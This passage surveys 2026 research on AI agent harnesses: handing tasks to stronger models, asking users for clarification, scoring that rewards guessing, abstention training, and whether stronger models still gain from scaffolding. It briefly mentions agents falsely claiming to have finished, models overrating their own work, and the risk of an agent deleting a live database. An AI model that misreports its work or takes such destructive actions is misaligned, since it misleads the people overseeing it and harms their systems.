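A cheap model can attempt every task and pass the doubtful ones to a stronger model. Most such systems decide whether to hand over a task either before the cheap model starts or after it finishes. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) proposes deciding while the cheap model is still writing, a method called Bayesian self-escalation. After each token, the system updates its estimate of the chance that the finished answer will be right. It hands the task to the stronger model when the estimate falls below a threshold like the one derived above, raised slightly to reflect the cost of the remaining tokens.

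Shaikh tested a simpler version, with one fixed threshold, on 257 short Python exercises. The weaker model was Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, and the stronger one was the 7-billion-parameter version. A small classifier estimated the chance of success from the weaker model's token probabilities.

| Method | Exercises solved | Tokens written, relative to the small model alone |
|---|---|---|
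| Small model alone | 62.3% | 1.00 |
| Hand over after a full attempt | 75.0% | 1.41 |
| Hand over partway | 74.7% | 0.98 |
| Large model alone | 80.9% | Not reported |

The system handed over 37% of the exercises, on average 29% of the way through the small model's answer. Handing over partway was almost as accurate as waiting for a full attempt and used about 30% fewer tokens.

The mixed system still left 65 exercises unsolved, compared with 49 for the large model alone. The saving in computation is uncertain because the large model uses more computation per token. If computation per token is proportional to model size and all exercises are about equally long, the mixed system needs very roughly 40% less computation than the large model alone. This estimate leaves out the computation needed to read the small model's unfinished work.

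The small model failed on 97 exercises, or 38%. The system handed over about that many, but not always the ones the small model had failed. Handing over 37% at random would have solved about 69% of the exercises, and handing over exactly the 97 failures would have solved 83.3%. Neither model solved the remaining 43 exercises.

Deciding early whether to stop or ask for help saves more tokens but relies on weaker evidence. The estimate's discrimination rose from 0.51 near the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end. Failures that look like successes are a particular problem. When Shaikh gave 30% of simulated failures the same signals as successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system handed over fewer tasks even though it needed more help.

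### Asking the user

A stronger model can't help if only the customer has the missing information. In the earlier example of a customer whose "last order" could mean either of two orders, the agent has a 50% chance of picking the right one. With B = 1 and C = 9, guessing is worth −4. If her answer raises the chance of success to 98%, asking is worth 0.8, minus a penalty for interrupting her.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this on long tasks. They took tasks that the leading models could complete, removed one or two details from the instructions, and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user who knew them. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on tasks that involve many different tools.

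| Model | Full instructions | One detail missing | Same, with questions | Two details missing | Same, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 74% | 39% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 45% | 68% | 40% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 50% | 71% | 44% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 45% | 76% | 36% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 53% | 63% | 39% | 66% |

By asking questions, agents recovered much of the lost success, but not all. Vague wording, such as "the file", could be harder for agents to handle than a missing detail, because they confidently made a wrong assumption instead of noticing that they lacked information.

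Agents could reliably complete some of the tasks without the missing detail, so asking for it would only interrupt the user. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and the Gemini models asked too few. The harness also affects how often agents ask. *AM-Bench* (2026) reports that agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the others. It also estimates that clarifying an unclear goal would raise success by about 15 percentage points, compared with only about 3 for clarifying constraints.

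Real users may not know the answer to an agent's question. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, concludes that a question is useful only if the user can answer it and the answer affects whether the task succeeds. Someone who reports a bug can usually describe what appeared on the screen, but not the program's internal state.

Prompting a model to ask for clarification may not be enough to produce good questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models prompted this way either asked for clarification on every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The researchers instead trained a 7-billion-parameter model, rewarding each question by how much the user's reply raised the probability that a separate model assigned to the correct answer. "Which of the two orders do you mean?" would earn a reward, while "Can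 you tell me more?" would earn little if the reply didn't settle which order the user meant. The trained model outperformed the strongest competing method on three question-answering tests, even though that method used a larger model.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep guessing because developers train and score them in ways that reward guessing. If a correct answer gets one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" gets zero, any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

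Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses on those 40, gets four right and 36 wrong, and scores 64. If each wrong answer lost a point, the first would still score 60 but the second would score 28.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for an error, so a target of 90% gives a penalty of nine points. This reverses the threshold rule by calculating the penalty from the confidence target.

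Training with such penalties is difficult. In an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues, the model behaved almost the same whatever the confidence target. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trace this to a common training method that has the model answer each question several times, then adjusts each reward by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, a one-point penalty gives rewards of +1 and −1, which the adjustment leaves unchanged. A nine-point penalty gives +1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a spread of 5, so the adjusted rewards are also +1 and −1, and the difference the model was supposed to learn is lost.

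He and colleagues dropped the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets, so that very large penalties would not destabilise training. When they raised the target from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model abstained on 49% of questions instead of 19%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% target. Wrong answers fell from roughly 26% of all questions to 10%, but correct answers also fell, from about 55% to 41%.

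Training a model to abstain may not be better than training it to answer well and then using a threshold to choose which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches when both answered the same share of questions, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. One method, TruthRL, rewards correct answers with +1, abstentions with 0 and errors with −1. With TruthRL, the error rate among answered questions averaged 26.9%. It averaged 26.0% when models were trained only for accuracy and a probe of their internal states was used to choose which answers to withhold.

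TruthRL did better than applying a threshold to the original model, but mainly because the training improved its answers. About 84% of the questions it declined were ones the original model had got wrong, compared with about 85% for a threshold based on agreement among the original model's samples. The threshold was also easier to adjust, because a developer can change it in the harness without retraining. Retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining changed the share of questions it answered by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings.

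## Do stronger models still need these additions?

Stronger models need less help with familiar work, such as fixing a bug from a written report. On harder and more open-ended tasks, they sometimes gain more from a complex harness than weaker models do. Training can also build some of these additions into the model, although a model of a given size can learn only a limited amount.

### Two predictions

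One prediction is that additions lose value as models improve, because a stronger model leaves fewer errors to correct. An imperfect addition can then do more harm than good, like the checker that helped a 95% accurate model but hurt a 99% accurate one. The opposite prediction is that additions gain value, because stronger models use them better. For example, a model can't benefit from helper agents if it can't give them clear instructions.

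Both effects can operate at once:

- gain = share of tasks the model fails alone × share of those failures it can fix with the harness

Here are some made-up figures:

| Model and task | Fails alone | Failures it can fix with the harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, fixing bugs | 90% | 5% | 4.5 points |
| Average model, fixing bugs | 50% | 40% | 20 points |
| Strong model, fixing bugs | 5% | 80% | 4 points |
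| Strong model, writing a whole program | 60% | 50% | 30 points |

On bug fixes, the gain rises and then falls as the model improves, so a study of weak and average models would support the second prediction, while a study of average and strong models would support the first. The strong model gains only 4 points, but this removes most of its failures, cutting them from 5% to 1%. The formula does not account for correct work that the harness spoils.

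### Ten models on three benchmarks

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, compared two programming harnesses. The first, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model little more than a command line, while the second, OpenCode, is a full product with its own tools and ways of managing the model's history. They ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in both, without lengthy reasoning.

On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which asks agents to repair reported problems in real software, OpenCode's lead fell from 6.0 percentage points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest. Those leads are only 18 and 8 tasks, so some of the fall could be chance. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode did little for DeepSeek-R1, helped the intermediate models more, and made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V4-Pro (34.3% compared with 33.7%).

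OpenCode stopped helping with DeepSeek-V4-Pro even though the model still failed about two thirds of the tasks. The harness apparently doesn't address the remaining failures.

Public results on SWE-bench Verified also show shrinking gains. The OpenHands harness beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet. It removed 29% of the older model's failures and 16% of the newer one's. The gain from another harness fell from 10.4 points to 7.5, but it removed about the same share of failures with both models (22% and 21%).

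The pattern reversed on two less familiar benchmarks. ProgramBench gives an agent a working program and asks it to write new code that behaves the same way, often tens of thousands of lines. On 70 of these tasks, only the newest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better with OpenCode. On GitTaskBench, which has 54 varied tasks that an agent must do with the help of existing code, the benefit began with Qwen3.6-Max among the Qwen models and DeepSeek-V3.1 among the DeepSeek models.

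Hu and colleagues point out that repairing a reported problem follows a fairly fixed routine and usually changes only a few files. Developers may also have trained recent models on this kind of work, in which case the models have already learned the routine a harness would supply. The experiment did not test this explanation.

An experiment on general-assistant questions gave less clear results. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted that the best models would depend least on the harness, then ran five models in three harnesses. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst harness was 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model tested, and 13 points for Claude Opus 4.7, the largest. On the harder questions, Opus had a gap of 28 points, which contradicts the prediction, but that figure excludes runs that a software fault stopped. If those runs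 count as failures, the gap is 14 points for Opus and 20 for Haiku. The simplest harness also had different tools from the other two, which could explain part of the gaps.

### Which parts helped the strongest models

Hu and colleagues then added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and ran the two newest models on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. The table shows the change in percentage points from starting scores of 42.9 for Qwen3.7-Max and 45.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

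| Addition | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Helper agents designed for this task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Shortening the history (context compression) | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All the parts together | +7.4 | +6.2 |
| OpenCode, for comparison | +8.8 | +7.3 |

A to-do list and a set of optional written guides brought smaller gains. Helper agents with general roles, such as analysing requirements or designing the architecture, lowered both models' scores.

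The task-specific helpers studied the original program's behaviour, compared the new program with it, and reviewed the work before submission. Two of these jobs are checks, so checking still seems to have helped strong models on a task with an outside source of truth. Hu and colleagues suggest that the general helpers added coordination work and produced material that didn't fit the program's detailed requirements.

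Context compression cut the text the models read by 54% and 77%, but it probably also removed requirements and test results they needed later. The medical agents described earlier had to summarise their history because it exceeded their input limit. Compression can therefore help when the history is too long for the model, but it can hurt when the full history would fit.

In two cases the researchers describe, the full set of parts improved how the agent explored the original program. When rebuilding jq, a data-processing tool, the agent in the basic harness tried the original 133 times but passed only 25% of the tests. With all the parts, it tried the original 43 times and passed 68%. On a calendar program, the basic agent tried the original just three times and passed 62%, while the full version tried it 45 times and passed 75%.

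### Harnesses written by stronger models

A strong model can also write a harness for a weaker one. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, tested this in 72 runs, using questions about what people in short stories know, believe or want:

1. The strong model, or builder, received 195 sample questions with answers.
2. It wrote a harness for the weaker model, tested it on the samples and revised it, using about five rounds of testing on average.
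3. The researchers ran the finished harness on the full set of 3,900 questions.

GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.8% on its own. With these harnesses, its average score was 76.3%, and its best was 91.2%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored only 61.9% without a harness, so adding a good harness helped more than switching to the larger model. A harness designed by people did slightly better, at 93.9%.

Five of the builders also wrote harnesses for a stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 76.1% alone. The harnesses raised its score by 11.0 points on average, compared with 26.2 for GPT-5.4-mini. However, they removed similar shares of the two models' errors, 46% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 51% for GPT-5.4-mini. Most of the difference in points therefore came from the stronger model making fewer errors to begin with.

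The average hides some harm to the stronger model:

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.5 Flash alone | With a harness (average) |
|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 49% | 92% |
| MMToM-QA | 75% | 84% |
| Hi-ToM | 82% | 77% |
| MuMA-ToM | 98% | 96% |

Adding a harness lowered Gemini's score in nine of the 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, but never lowered GPT-5.4-mini's. A developer could avoid much of this harm by using the harness only for the kinds of questions the model often gets wrong.

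Much of the gain came from code that answered questions without calling the weaker model. In the runs that recorded how each answer was produced, fixed rules produced about 94% of the BigToM answers, and harnesses that relied more on rules generally scored higher. The rules work because the benchmark's questions follow regular patterns, which real customers' messages may not. GPT-5.4-mini also gained 17 to 22 points from harnesses it wrote for itself, so part of the benefit didn't require a stronger model to write the harness.

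### Models small enough for a home computer

*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested five harnesses on 18 office and programming tasks, using models that fit on an ordinary graphics card. A program scored each agent's output files from 0 to 1. Wang and Huang designed one of the harnesses, Mingbird, for small models.

| Harness | 0.75 billion parameters | 1.9 billion | 3.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
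|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mingbird | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| pi | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| goose | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| OpenCode | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Mingbird's lead over its best rival was far smaller with the largest model than with the smallest, which seems to support the first prediction. But the gap between the best and worst harness did not shrink. The 3.7-billion-parameter model also comes from a different family, and several tasks were too easy to separate the best harnesses at the largest size. Wang and Huang conclude that they can't tell from four sizes whether the harness matters more or less as models grow. The scores are also noisy. Two further sets of runs with Mingbird and the smallest model averaged 0.50 and 0.43 instead of 0.66.

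Mingbird's main design idea is to reject an agent's claim that it has finished until the work passes six automatic checks. Turning those checks off lowered the score by 0.08 and 0.12 with the two smallest models and made almost no difference with the two larger ones. None of these changes was clearly different from zero.

A rule that stops the agent from repeating the same call seems to have mattered more. Removing it lowered the smallest model's score by 0.41, and on eight tasks the agent produced a required file only when the rule was on. In one run in pi, which did not interrupt such repetition, the smallest model sent the same failing command 273 times, until its input was full. Mingbird blocked the repeated call and cleared part of the history, and the same model finished the task with a score of 0.79. The largest model produced at least one required file on every task in pi, so it needed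 this protection much less.

Across all the harnesses, 127 of 357 usable runs produced none of the required files, and 85 of those ended normally. Software that treated a normal ending as success would have missed all 85 failures.

### One sentence against a full procedure

*When Agent Governance Helps* (Johnson and Naimi, 2026) tested whether written instructions improve agents that handle healthcare paperwork, such as requests for an insurer to approve treatment in advance. The full instructions were a procedure of about 5,200 characters. Another version added one sentence telling the agent to reread every record it wrote and confirm that the change had been saved.

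These are the results for Qwen3.6, a model with 35 billion parameters, on 20 tasks:

| Instructions | Tasks passed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 2 | 0.43 |
| Full procedure | 1 | 0.39 |
| Shortened procedure | 2 | 0.48 |
| One sentence | 4 | 0.59 |

Adding the sentence raised the number of tasks passed from two to four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An improvement is plausible, though, because the sentence addresses the weaker models' most common mistake, which was to take an action without confirming that it had worked. The full procedure gave the model many other things to keep track of.

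The full procedure had mixed effects on stronger models. On 25 requests for advance approval, it raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 24% to 40% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 12% to 32%, but did not change GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate. On tasks where the agent reviewed such requests for the insurer, the procedure lowered Gemini's average score by 0.25.

Johnson and Naimi argue that long procedures help only models with spare capacity. They infer this capacity largely from the results, so their explanation is hard to test and of little use to developers trying to predict which models will benefit.

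The strongest result came from replacing the general procedure with a description of what finished work should contain in each case, based on the insurer's policy and published standards. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate on advance approvals rose from 40% to 68% with a single attempt at each task. Johnson and Naimi refined this method while testing it on the same benchmark, which may have inflated the gain. The result is still consistent with the one from ProgramBench, where task-specific helpers raised scores and general ones lowered them.

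### How training builds additions into a model

Training a model on checked answers is one way to build an addition into it. The model attempts a task many times, a verifier accepts some of the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to use the methods that led to acceptance. If attempts in which the model rechecks a total pass more often, it can learn to recheck totals without being told to. This would help explain why reasoning models gained little from the separate self-checks described earlier.

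The model can also learn errors that the verifier fails to catch. In the earlier example, 30 of every 40 accepted attempts were right, so training on all 40 would reward wrong work a quarter of the time. Training with a more accurate verifier can therefore reduce errors even if the finished agent never uses it.

Developers can also train a model on records of a model working inside a harness. They save the model's calls, rejected attempts and corrections, and usually keep only the runs that succeeded. They then train a model to write the whole record as one response. If this works, the model can carry out the harness's procedure by itself.

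Neither method can replace lookups of current records or permissions enforced by software.

### What small models failed to absorb

In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tested how much of a harness's benefit a model can learn from such records. They began with tiny models of about 680,000 parameters, which completed sequences of nested brackets or solved Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The harness searched among possible moves and could backtrack when a path looked bad.

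The researchers then trained a model of the same size on records of these searches. It remained far less accurate than the original model with the harness. More records, longer training and different formats did not close the gap.

Three changes did narrow or close it:

- **A larger model.** Sufficiently large models matched the small model with its harness and eventually beat it.
- **A simpler harness.** A model of the same size could learn a rule that deleted a fixed number of tokens after an error and tried again. It matched the harness on familiar kinds of problems, but not fully on unfamiliar ones.
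- **Longer reasoning.** On arithmetic problems with 20 steps, a model matched the harness when it had learned to write out at least 19 of them.

A similar gap appeared in competition mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B solved about 31% of problems by itself. The largest harness raised accuracy to 43.6% using 85 calls, in which the model wrote 64 solutions and combined them in groups until one remained. After training on records from such harnesses, the model reached only about 36% in a single response, which recovered roughly two fifths of the gain.

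A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the records did better than the smaller model with its harness. But the larger model was probably better at mathematics from the start, so this doesn't show how much it learned to do what the harness does.

Gai and colleagues also tried the harness on QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on a much larger model's proofs and then with reinforcement learning. Versions of the harness with up to seven calls brought no clear gain, but one with 40 calls did. The earlier training may have made the small harnesses unnecessary. However, the test problems came from the set used in the model's reinforcement learning, which could also have left less room for improvement.

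### What the theorem proves

Gai and colleagues also proved that, whatever the training method, some models can't internalize a certain search procedure for deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links.

With a harness, the model only has to say whether a link runs directly from one given point to another. The harness keeps a list of the points it has reached, asks about the links from each one and adds any new points. For a network of 1,000 points, this takes at most a million questions. Without the harness, the model receives the whole network and has to decide whether a route exists. The proof that it can't always do so has four steps:

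1. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a language model with a fixed number of layers can compute only what a certain kind of fixed-depth circuit can compute. Computer scientists call this class of problems TC⁰.
2. A little written reasoning doesn't change this. Suppose the input has length n and the model may write 3 × log₂(n) symbols, each a 0 or a 1. There are only n³ possible texts, and a circuit of fixed depth can check them all side by side.
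3. Simple circuits can convert every problem in a larger class, called NL, into a question about routes. If the model could answer every route question, every problem in NL would also be in TC⁰.
4. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NL are not in TC⁰. If they are right, the model can't answer every route question.

The result depends on that last belief, which has not been proved. It also applies only to models whose reasoning is limited to a fixed multiple of log₂(n) symbols, where n is the length of the input. For an input of a million symbols, log₂(n) is about 20, so the limit is a fixed multiple of 20 symbols. Current reasoning models can write thousands. A model allowed to write enough could list the points it has reached and carry out the search itself.

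The theorem also concerns correctness on every possible network, and a model that fails on some very large networks could still handle every network its users have. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect that some procedures will need either a harness or long reasoning, but it doesn't show that agents will always need a particular harness.

### The case for general methods

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that hand-built additions tend to lose in the end to general methods that use more computation. He writes that these methods have been the most effective in 70 years of AI research because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers build human knowledge into their systems because it helps during a typical project, when the available computation hardly changes.

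Sutton gives the example of computer chess. Most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search.

For agents, the argument applies most strongly to parts that make an agent work the way a person would, such as fixed stages or general roles for helper agents. It applies less to repeated attempts and automatic tests, which turn extra computation into better results. People wrote the chess program's search procedure too, but it improved as computers became faster.

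Sutton's argument is about the long run, so a hand-built part may still be worthwhile for a product that ships this year. The experiment by Qian and colleagues also suggests that such parts are becoming easier to replace, since a strong model can write a useful harness after a few rounds of testing.

### Parts that a developer removed

Anthropic has described how its harnesses changed as its models improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early when it approached the limit on how much text it could process, so Anthropic added context resets to the harness, according to its *Scaling Managed Agents*.

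Later models needed less of this support. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes Anthropic's work on agents that build complete applications. A commentary on that post, *A Harness Is a Hypothesis About What the Model Cannot Do Yet*, explains that Claude Opus 4.5 could work in one continuous session while the harness automatically summarised older material. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic could also stop dividing the work into short stages, called sprints.

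These changes support the first prediction for parts that kept a model on track during long tasks, but they are weaker evidence about checks. Rajasekaran's design included a separate agent to evaluate the work because models tend to overrate their own work, and being able to work for longer doesn't remove that tendency. The reports are also a developer's account of its own products rather than experiments that changed one part at a time.

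Rajasekaran, quoted in *The Latticework* (2026), recommends testing the assumption behind each part of a harness. After a model upgrade, a developer can do this by switching off one part at a time and rerunning the same tasks. But an average score is a poor guide to whether to remove protection against rare disasters. An agent could complete hundreds of test tasks without trying to delete a live database, so a lock that prevents deletion would appear to add nothing.
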